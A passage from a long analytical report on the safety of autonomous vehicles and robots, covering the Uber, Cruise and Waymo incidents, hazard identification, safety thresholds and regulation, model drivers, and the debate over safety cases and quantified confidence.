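|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and driving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
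| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman, who was walking steadily across the road. Its software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of its class, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object that was standing still.

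The software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. It never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, so the crash cannot be blamed on this restriction. According to the NTSB, the software might have predicted her crossing from her observed speed if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they made the software wait for a second before any hard braking. If it could no longer avoid a crash after that, it slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to below 20 mph, if we ignore the time brakes take to build up. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause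 and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors.

Definition, implementation and mitigation all failed in this case. The required behaviour did not cover people crossing outside a crosswalk, the tracking software discarded information it had already gathered, and the main safeguard was one person with little supervision. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

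A better list would have helped, although jaywalking was already a known hazard (area 2 in ISO 21448). Test operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for this. However, the software's requirements did not account for jaywalking. Uber later simulated the crash with software that kept the tracking history and allowed for jaywalking. The new version recognised the woman from 88 m away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result is better evidence that this failure could be fixed than that the new software would handle other unexpected situations.

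### A fallback that caused harm: San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi's software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. Its fallback after a side collision was to clear the lane rather than stay put. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Exponent thought that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

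Here the mitigation itself caused harm. The car is meant to pull over because stopping in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The definition of the required behaviour was also at fault, since it let the car move after a collision even without evidence that nobody was underneath. Misclassifying the impact was an implementation failure, but a sound definition would have made it much less dangerous.

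Nobody could list every way in which a person might end up under a car. This one was rare: in its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. But the team didn't need to imagine the other driver, because a list of hazardous states, as opposed to events, needs only one entry for "a person is under the car after a collision". That entry leads directly to a rule that the car must stay still until somebody has checked. The rule also means more blocked lanes and more cars waiting for a person to answer.

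### Too many questions at once: San Francisco, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm a decision before acting on it. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a reply. Fortune (2025) described cars stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve round them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed, though Waymo does not give this as a cause.

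Queues like this grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes. A test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the problem, because the car would get its answer within seconds.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives Waymo's count of 1,593 stops longer than two minutes among the 829 cars in the affected area. The car eventually drove on in 96% of these cases, but somebody may have had to fetch it in up to 64 others. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold.

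*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 city leaders questioned Waymo about the delays. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The arrangements for helping stuck cars and for getting them out of an ambulance's way had therefore failed together.

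The rule for a single car was sound, and the cars mostly followed it. The failure was in the confirmation requests, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when it had few cars. Waymo found that they worked in smaller power cuts, but they became a hazard as the fleet grew.

Waymo's list of hazards evidently included a dark traffic light. Hundreds of cars requesting help at dark lights at the same time was either missing from the list or not taken seriously enough. Waymo called the event a unique challenge, while SFMTA replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen. The city wants stricter rules for robotaxis, so it has a reason to emphasise how foreseeable the event was, but its records support the claim. During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. An analyst who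 applied the HAZOP guideword "more" to the number of requests would probably have found the weakness in advance.

### Working with an incomplete list

Better lists would have helped in all three cases, but the cases don't prove that a list can be complete. Investigators judged what was foreseeable when they already knew what had happened, and a hazard is much easier to describe afterwards. Engineers who accept that some hazards will be missing from the list have several ways to limit the damage.

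One approach is to narrow the operating domain. Burton and colleagues give the example of cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking. They point out that every such restriction gives up some of what the system was meant to do. Restricting where a system operates also doesn't control what happens there. Uber's car was on a route the company had mapped in detail, and Waymo's cars were in a city the company knew well.

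Lower speed is a more general protection because it also reduces harm from situations that nobody has listed. When Uber resumed testing, it kept to a one-mile loop and a maximum of 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 m to stop from 25 mph, compared with about 29 m from 45 mph, which Uber had previously allowed.

Another approach is for the system to detect the edge of its competence and become more cautious. This is fairly easy for a measurable limit such as 100 lux and hard for a situation nobody has described, but there are often indirect signs. In Tempe, the software reclassified one object many times within about four seconds. A monitor could have slowed the car in response without identifying the object. Any impact could have been a similar sign for Cruise, as could the length of the queue for Waymo. The difficulty is false alarms, since ordinary traffic also contains many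 objects that are briefly hard to classify, and Uber had introduced its fatal one-second delay to avoid overreacting.

Designers can also aim for resilience, the ability to keep harm small and recover when something unexpected happens. After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This helps with power cuts, but other events, such as an earthquake, could cause a similar rush of requests. A more resilient design would limit the harm when requests go unanswered, for example by having each car leave the junction and park before the queue gets too long. SFMTA has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. These exercises may reveal problems that engineers looking at a single car would miss.

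### Searching for rare scenarios automatically

Computers can try far more combinations than a team of analysts. Hodge and colleagues built a search that runs on a laptop. One language model writes test scenarios from a description of the system, its surroundings and its requirements, and a different model criticises them so that the first can improve them. A simulator runs each scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or reaches too few of its targets, the search generates similar scenarios next. Otherwise it generates different ones.

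The researchers tested the search method on a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. The robot had learned to navigate by trial and error in 15 million randomly generated scenarios. The search and two random methods each produced 512 scenarios. The search found more scenarios in which the robot failed than the random methods did, and its scenarios caused more collisions. In the worst scenario, with obstacles crowded around the starting point, the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs and ran out of time in 15 of them. The written descriptions helped the researchers see what the bad scenarios had in common.

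Random generation covered the room more evenly, whereas the search tended to place obstacles in patterns such as walls and circles and usually used the maximum number. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods. They acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage and that a simulator differs from the real world. All the obstacles in their tests were also stationary.

A more basic limit is that the search can vary only what its scenario format includes, in this case obstacles and tiles. It might find an arrangement of furniture nobody would have thought of, but it could not have found the power cut, because the format doesn't include an electricity supply or remote staff. Automated search makes a list much more thorough for the factors engineers have already chosen, but discovering a missing factor still takes people with different experience, or an incident.

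A team also cannot apply the Good-Turing estimate to what the search finds, because the search deliberately produces more scenarios like the bad ones. Its results are therefore not a fair sample of what the robot will meet at work.

### What would settle the point

The disagreement is partly factual, and operators could test it. A company would deposit a fixed list of scenarios and hazards with an independent body and keep its vehicles driving. After a few million miles, outsiders would check which hazardous events the list had covered. They would have to agree in advance how broad an entry can be, because an entry such as "something unexpected happens" would cover every event.

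If the share of unlisted events fell quickly from one period to the next, and new kinds became rare, confidence in the system's safety in that city could be based mostly on a list. If the share hardly changed, the distribution of events would have a heavy tail, with many kinds that each occur rarely, and adding entries to the list would be a poor use of the next month. The result could easily differ between a robotaxi and an office robot, and a new city or a much larger fleet would require a new test.

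Outsiders can't yet do this even for stoppages. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the state regulator, so San Francisco does not know where the 1,593 stoppages happened or how long each lasted.

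## How safe is safe enough, and compared with whom

Even a complete list of hazards would not settle how much risk may remain after engineers have dealt with them. All five views of where confidence comes from depend on an answer to that question. A mileage test requires a target rate, a proof about braking requires parameter values that somebody considers cautious enough, and SACE's top claim that a system is "sufficiently safe" has no meaning until somebody defines "sufficiently". Hawkins and colleagues leave that decision to others. The office robot's limit of one harmful contact in 10,000 hours also had no stated reason.

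### Four candidate thresholds

The simplest threshold is that autonomous cars should cause fewer casualties than average human driving. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, which supporters of the threshold see as a strength because those drivers are on the road. If autonomous cars that are slightly safer than average take over a representative sample of all trips, fewer people get hurt. The argument weakens if the cars replace transport that is already safer than average. Robotaxis that take passengers from sober professional drivers or buses could beat the average and still increase casualties.

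A careful and competent driver is a stricter comparison. A pedestrian can reasonably expect every driver to be sober and watching the road, and courts don't excuse a drunk driver just because other people also drive drunk. But nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers, so the comparison has to rely on an estimate or model of how they would perform.

A third threshold, the absence of unreasonable risk, doesn't require a comparison with humans. ISO 26262 defines safety this way, and counts a risk as unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. Assessors can therefore consider who gets hurt and whether the maker already knew about a fault, but they can easily disagree about which risks are unreasonable.

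British safety law has long required risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine, the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is necessary unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under ALARP, being safer than a poor comparator is not enough. On its own, though, ALARP could permit a machine that is more dangerous than a person if no reasonably practicable measure would make it safer. British regulators therefore combine it with an upper limit on tolerable risk.

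Suppose ten office robots replace couriers who push trolleys, and together the robots work 25,000 hours a year. Over the same hours, average couriers would cause five harmful contacts, careful couriers would cause two, and the robots cause 2.5. One in five of the robots' contacts involves someone on crutches, although only 1% of staff use crutches. The makers know that the robots pass these people too closely. Soft bumpers for the fleet would cost £1,500 a year and prevent one contact a year, and the owners value preventing a contact at £1,000.

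| Threshold | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer casualties than average | 2.5 contacts against 5 | Pass |
| Careful and competent courier | 2.5 contacts against 2 | Fail |
| No unreasonable risk | A known fault gives people on crutches about 25 times their colleagues' risk | Fail, on most people's judgement |
| ALARP | The bumpers cost 1.5 times the harm they prevent, which is not grossly disproportionate | Fail until the owners fit them |

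With the bumpers on and the fault repaired, the robots would pass all four. If a much better bumper went on sale a year later, the unchanged robots could fail ALARP again.

### What the law now asks for

Britain's benchmark for automated vehicles is the careful driver, with the average driver as a second test. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims: authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them. The Statement needs the approval of both Houses of Parliament to take effect, and the government cannot authorise vehicles under the Act until it does.

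The government published a draft on 17 June 2026 that sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The accompanying consultation, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists three possible standards that the Law Commissions had proposed earlier: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and an overall record better than the average driver's. Respondents to the Commissions agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The Department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard than the draft's in a measurable way, and that demanding one would delay the vehicles and their expected safety benefits.

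It also decided against a numerical target, such as requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Small early deployments would not produce enough data for a statistically significant result, local police records are not always reliable, and officials would learn the collision rate only after they had authorised the vehicle. The draft therefore lists ten principles about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and driving predictably.

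The Department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe, collectively, as careful drivers. This inference is weaker for machines than for people. A learner who handles an hour of traffic well will almost certainly recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, but a car that drives just as well for that hour may not. The government will still need statistics later, because it must report each year on whether the fleet is meeting both of the Act's aims.

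In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the industry body techUK supports the standard and its lack of numerical targets, but wants more guidance on how officials will apply the principles. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that being "considerate around" children and disabled people sounds weaker than what a careful driver owes them. They also want vehicles to minimise risk actively, whereas under the draft vehicles need only "seek to" do so.

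The consultation closed on 9 September. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027. As of early October 2026, Britain's standard is therefore still a draft with no legal effect.

The UN rules of June 2026 contain similar wording. The Department for Transport quotes them as requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as a general concept. They also require freedom from unreasonable risk, so a manufacturer has to meet two of the four thresholds. European law already included the second requirement, as the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime (EUR-Lex).

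The UN wording doesn't define the competent driver. Under proposed guidance, summarised in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept. A manufacturer may compare its system with a model driver, check for particular behaviours, or combine the two, with no presumption that either approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with quite different drivers in mind. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority has the more concrete idea of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

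### Building a model driver

A model driver is a set of equations that predicts what a competent person would do in a given situation. Engineers reconstruct or simulate a dangerous event, replace the automated system with the model, and compare the outcomes.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, contains an early example. One of its scenarios is a slower car cutting in from the next lane. The model driver works as follows:

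1. The driver can perceive a risk once the other car has moved more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.
2. Judging the risk takes 0.4 s.
3. Another 0.75 s passes before the brakes start to act.
4. Braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the car behind is 10 m/s faster. It gains 11.5 m during the first 1.15 s, about 5.5 m while the braking builds up, and another 3.9 m before the speeds match. The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m. If the other car cuts in 25 m ahead, a competent driver could avoid the collision, so the automated system must avoid it too. If the gap is 15 m, the model driver would crash, and the regulation doesn't require the system to do more than is physically possible.

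Fixed delays make the test easy to repeat, but people's reaction times vary. They brake quickly when the car in front suddenly gets much closer, and slowly when a situation becomes dangerous gradually. Engström and colleagues at Waymo therefore built a model in which the delay depends on how fast evidence of something unexpected builds up, and fitted it to recordings of real traffic conflicts. Waymo calls the modelled driver NIEON, for non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict. No real person is always unimpaired and attentive, so NIEON is well above average.

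In 2022 Waymo compared its software with the NIEON driver model in simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes. Each took the place of the road user who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo built the model, chose the crashes and ran the simulations, although it published the method for others to examine.

Both models start at the moment danger arises, with the speed and position of the vehicle they replace. They therefore measure how well a driver reacts, but not whether a careful driver would have approached more slowly. This omission matters little on a motorway but could determine the result outside a school.

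### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty and had just dropped off a passenger at the school, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The NTSB reports that the girl had minor injuries and did not require medical transport.

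Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car detected her as soon as she began to emerge, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to Waymo's peer-reviewed model (presumably NIEON), a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report points out that the claim is hard to verify because Waymo has not released a video.

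The claim is at least plausible. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², starting to brake about 0.3 s earlier accounts for the difference between an impact at 14 mph and one at 6 mph, and that is a modest advantage for a computer. The benefit to the girl was larger than 0.3 s suggests, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

The objection is that a careful driver might well have slowed down before the child appeared, and so would not have been in the same situation. NHTSA notes that the incident happened at drop-off time within two blocks of a school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

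Waymo's own figure allows a rough estimate of how much this would have mattered. Assume that the attentive human takes one second to start braking and then brakes at 7 m/s². To hit the girl at 14 mph from 17 mph, the driver must have been about 8.9 m away when she appeared. The same driver at other speeds would have done as follows:

| Driver | Speed on approach | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 25 mph |
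| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | about 8 mph |
| Attentive human | 13 mph | stops about 0.7 m short |
| Waymo's car | about 17 mph | under 6 mph |

The one-second delay is a guess, but 0.75 s gives nearly the same pattern. The table also assumes that the girl would have been in the same place, but a slower car would have arrived later and might have missed her. On these numbers, slowing by 4 mph would have helped her more than the computer's faster reaction did.

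We can't tell from the speed limits how fast a careful driver would have gone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) reports that the crash happened about 40 feet beyond where the limit rises from 15 mph to 25 mph. At 17 mph the car was well within the limit there, but it had left the school zone only about two seconds earlier, and there were still children and parked cars past the sign. But many human drivers would have been accelerating towards 25 mph by then, and Waymo's car did very well compared with them.

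NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the people nearby. According to The Robot Report, investigators also expect to examine the system's intended behaviour, which would show whether Waymo intended its cars to slow down in such places. The NTSB published preliminary findings on 3 March. In early September its page still listed all aspects of the crash as under investigation and gave no probable cause.

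### The case for not waiting

A strict threshold can itself lead to more deaths, because ordinary crashes continue while developers try to meet it. Kalra and Groves made the best-known version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report. They compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer, under different assumptions about how quickly the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly every case, and over several decades the difference sometimes reached hundreds of thousands of American lives.

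Suppose, for example, that driverless cars could take over 100 billion miles of driving a year. At the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would kill 1,090 people a year over that distance. Cars that are 10% safer would save 109 of those lives. If it takes five years to make the cars 75% safer, releasing the 10% safer cars now would save 545 people in the meantime. The better cars would still arrive after five years, and might arrive sooner if the cars improve with experience on the road.

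The gain of 545 lives depends on early crashes not delaying the better cars. At 75% safer, those cars would save about 818 lives a year, so a scandal that kept them off the road for one more year would cancel the whole gain. Cruise suffered such a setback when it lost its Californian permits after the dragging crash of 2023, and it later gave up robotaxis, though Waymo carried on. The Department for Transport cites survey research suggesting that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly raise public support. A stricter threshold might therefore speed up adoption instead of delaying it.

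A second objection concerns who bears the risk. The 109 lives saved each year are a net figure, because the new cars will also kill some people who would otherwise have lived. If those victims are mostly pedestrians and the people saved are mostly passengers, pedestrians face more risk so that passengers can be safer, and nobody has asked them. The sixth principle in the British draft addresses this by ruling out a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Delay also has victims who never agreed to it, as defenders of early release can point out. That is a good reason to count them, but it doesn't justify a fault that developers could fix before release.

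Koopman and Widen raise a different problem, which counting lives saved and lost cannot resolve. If a person drives through a red light and kills someone, twenty years of safe driving are no defence against a claim of negligence. They argue that a driverless car should owe the same duty of care, so that its maker cannot excuse a negligent act by pointing to lives saved elsewhere. Software makes their point stronger in one respect, because every car with the same version may make the same mistake in the same circumstances, while a human driver's lapse endangers only the people nearby.

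The two kinds of threshold suit different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to admit a fleet has to consider total casualties. Waymo's injury record puts it far past the 10% improvement that Kalra and Groves considered, so their argument now matters mainly for newer operators. Once the cars are on the road, someone also has to judge individual acts, and a careful driver is the better comparison for those. If investigators conclude that the car in Santa Monica should have slowed down sooner, Waymo's good record elsewhere would not justify leaving its cars' behaviour near schools unchanged.

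## Whether safety cases earn the confidence they claim

Under the UN rules of June 2026, deciding whether a vehicle meets a threshold such as "as safe as a careful and competent driver" will depend heavily on a safety case. Engineers disagree about what writing a safety case achieves, and both sides cite the same accident. Supporters think it exposes faults, because the writers have to state every step of their argument and other people can attack it. Critics think it mainly persuades people, including the writers, because they set out to show that the system is safe.

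### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a fire broke out on XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. The aircraft exploded in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that leaking fuel had touched a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a bay with no fire suppression system. The danger came from design decisions made between about 1969 and 1989.

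The Nimrod had a safety case. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the summary of the 2009 review, which criticises all three:

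- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many.
- QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.
- The Ministry's team then classified the fire hazard as "tolerable" without a proper assessment.

Haddon-Cave says the safety case missed obvious risks. It did list the fire hazard, as number H73, but nobody assessed it properly, so a longer list would not have helped.

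The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. It blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during mid-air refuelling, and the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989. The RAF had also been using the aircraft more heavily since the late 1990s.

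Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted the military to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, write them in-house and involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had contributed to its safety case, and very few there knew it existed. The British military's current manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on such pitfalls but keeps the name "safety case".

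Many of his criticisms had been made before. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. If different industries keep making the same mistake, the method may encourage it, even though supporters can blame each failure on poor work.

### Leveson's objection

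Leveson (2011) makes this stronger criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. If the office robot's engineers have to show that it detects people early enough, they will probably collect tests in which it does. They are more likely to test it with a wheelchair user or a person behind a tall trolley if they have to find out how it could miss someone.

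She also objects to building a system first and arguing for its safety later. By then, changing the design is expensive, so the team has a strong reason to explain problems away. Tim Kelly, who developed the notation for safety arguments, calls the result an "apologetic safety case", in which the system doesn't quite work as intended but the team explains why that is acceptable.

The bias could also spread to the regulator. In a 2014 discussion on the System Safety mailing list, safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators who read a safety argument may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of challenging it. Peter Ladkin, another safety researcher, asked why the same problem doesn't badly affect the engineers who check aircraft designs for the American regulator, since many of them work for the manufacturers. His question suggests that bias depends on reviewers'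 habits and incentives as well as the format of the documents.

In a message to the same list, Leveson favoured rules that require particular tasks, like those in MIL-STD-882, an American military standard that requires hazard analysis and a plan for carrying it out. She accepted that this approach was imperfect, but thought it worse to set goals before engineers had methods to tell whether a design would meet them. Task-based rules are harder to satisfy with rhetoric, because an inspector can check whether the team did the analysis. But an inspector who checks only that could still approve a hazard log containing an entry like H73.

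*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) answers that a good safety case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. Most critics would agree, but requiring this doesn't ensure that people do it.

### What the studies show

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, as even their supporters acknowledge. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who helped to develop York's methods, dismiss some objections, such as the belief that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, but they consider the worry about confirmation bias credible. They also point out that people could ask the same questions about any safety activity, so the lack of evidence does not by itself favour Leveson's alternative.

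Leveson had gone further and claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson objects that she gave no source for this. He helped regulate British offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster, so he knows the system well but has an interest in defending it. His own evidence is not much better. The British figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they can't show what changed.

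Wilkinson also explains that such figures are hard to interpret because disasters are rare, other things change at the same time, and nobody can observe an accident that a safety case prevented. More frequent events are a poor substitute, because minor injuries at work do not reliably indicate how likely an explosion is.

He relies mainly on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Because the review covered perceived benefits, it is better evidence that people found the exercise useful than that fewer people died. It also can't separate the benefit of writing an argument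 from that of the hazard analysis the rules required.

In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments for fallacies and used the results to build a classification for authors and reviewers, which includes circular reasoning, unsupported assertions and the omission of key evidence. Their survey shows that a published safety case can contain bad reasoning, but not how often that leads to an unsafe system. It also partly supports the defenders of safety cases, since the researchers could find the fallacies only because somebody had written the arguments down.

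Experiments on safety cases are scarce. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tested whether the notation people use affects the structure of their argument. Such an effect would be useful to know about, but two arguments with different structures could both omit the same fault.

### Independent review and defeaters

The usual remedy for biased authors is an independent reviewer. Wilkinson says that British and Australian offshore regulators therefore strongly emphasise challenging each safety case. He thinks Leveson pays too little attention to how much depends on a capable regulator. In another message in the 2014 discussion, a participant argued that safety cases increase the need for adversarial review. According to that message, Leveson holds that strict rules reduce the effort that review requires.

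The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, so independence on paper is not enough. Haddon-Cave's preference for in-house work is also hard to reconcile with independence, because people who operate a system know its faults but may have grown used to them, while outsiders are less attached to the system but may never have seen it. A sensible compromise is for operators to help write the case and for outsiders to challenge it, with enough time to do so and the authority to stop the project.

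Assurance 2.0 makes this attack part of the safety case by having the team record defeaters, or reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. An undercutting defeater leaves open whether the claim is true, but shows that the evidence for it is weaker than it seemed. For the claim that the office robot detects people early enough to stop, the record might include:

| Defeater | Kind | How the team resolves it |
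|---|---|---|
| In one trial, the robot detected a person behind a trolley only from 3 m | Rebutting | Change the sensor's position and repeat the trials |
| Nobody in the tests was carrying a large box | Undercutting | Test with boxes and add the results |
| The laboratory's timestamps may be wrong by a second | Undercutting | Show from a second clock that they are accurate, which defeats the defeater |
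| Dust may gradually weaken the scanner | Undercutting | Clean and check it weekly, and openly accept the remaining doubt |

A stronger exercise is the countercase, in which a team argues that the system is *not* safe. Confirmation bias then helps, because the team has a reason to look for faults. The exercise works best if the team gains something by succeeding. A team that writes a countercase the week before launch, for a manager who wants to launch, will probably not try hard.

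Bloomfield and Rushby's standard for ending the search is "indefeasible" confidence, which allows for doubts if the team has considered them and none is serious enough to change the decision.

People who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" would probably have said they already met this standard. A record of defeaters is a better test than the team's own opinion, because an outsider can see which doubts the team considered and how it answered them. For the Nimrod, "two in five hazards are still open" would have been an obvious defeater of any claim that the team had dealt with the hazards. But somebody would have had to write it down, and BAE Systems had chosen not to mention it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), which aims to extend Assurance 2.0, still lists the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias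 among Assurance 2.0's limitations.

### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator who has to decide whether an argument is strong enough may want a number. Suppose the office robot's safety case requires ten claims to be true, and the team is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, the team would need about 99.5% confidence in each.

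The calculation is a useful warning against relying on a long list of claims because each seems likely to be true, but the claims may not be independent. If all ten depend on the same floor plan, they may be true or false together, and the probability that all ten are true could be as high as 95%. If the doubts never overlap, it could be as low as 50%. The other 40% in the independent case is the probability that at least one claim is false. It is not the probability of an accident, because the robot might be safe even if a claim is false.

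Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods. Many use Bayesian belief networks, in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims and evidence linked to it. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which can represent disbelief and uncertainty separately. For example, if nobody has tested the scanner on frosted glass, the team can record complete uncertainty instead of choosing a probability such as 50%.

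In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods for NASA. For each method, they tried to reproduce the inventors' own example and then varied it to see whether the answer stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. None of the other three passed the test, because two had no reproducible worked example and the third's example was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

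One common fault was that good evidence in one place could hide missing or unfavourable evidence in another. For example, suppose the robot has 21 hazards, and the team has complete evidence that it controls 20 of them and no evidence about the last. A simple average that counts complete evidence as 1 and no evidence as 0 gives a high score of 20/21, or about 95%, even if the last hazard is the one that kills somebody, as H73 did.

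Some results also depended on arbitrary decisions about how broadly to define each hazard. If the team splits its 20 controlled hazards into 200 narrower ones, the average rises to 200/201, or 99.5%, although the robot is the same. Multiplying the confidences has the opposite effect. If the team splits a single hazard that it is 99% confident about into ten narrower ones at 99% each, the joint confidence falls to about 90%.

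The evidence in favour of the methods was weak. Cyra and Górski tested theirs on 31 master's students, in three groups that each assessed a different kind of argument step. When students assessed the same step twice, their answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points on a five-point scale. The method's answers differed from the students' by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 points. Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging, but Cyra and Górski had used the same data to tune the method and to test it. Agreement between the method and the students also doesn't show that either was right.

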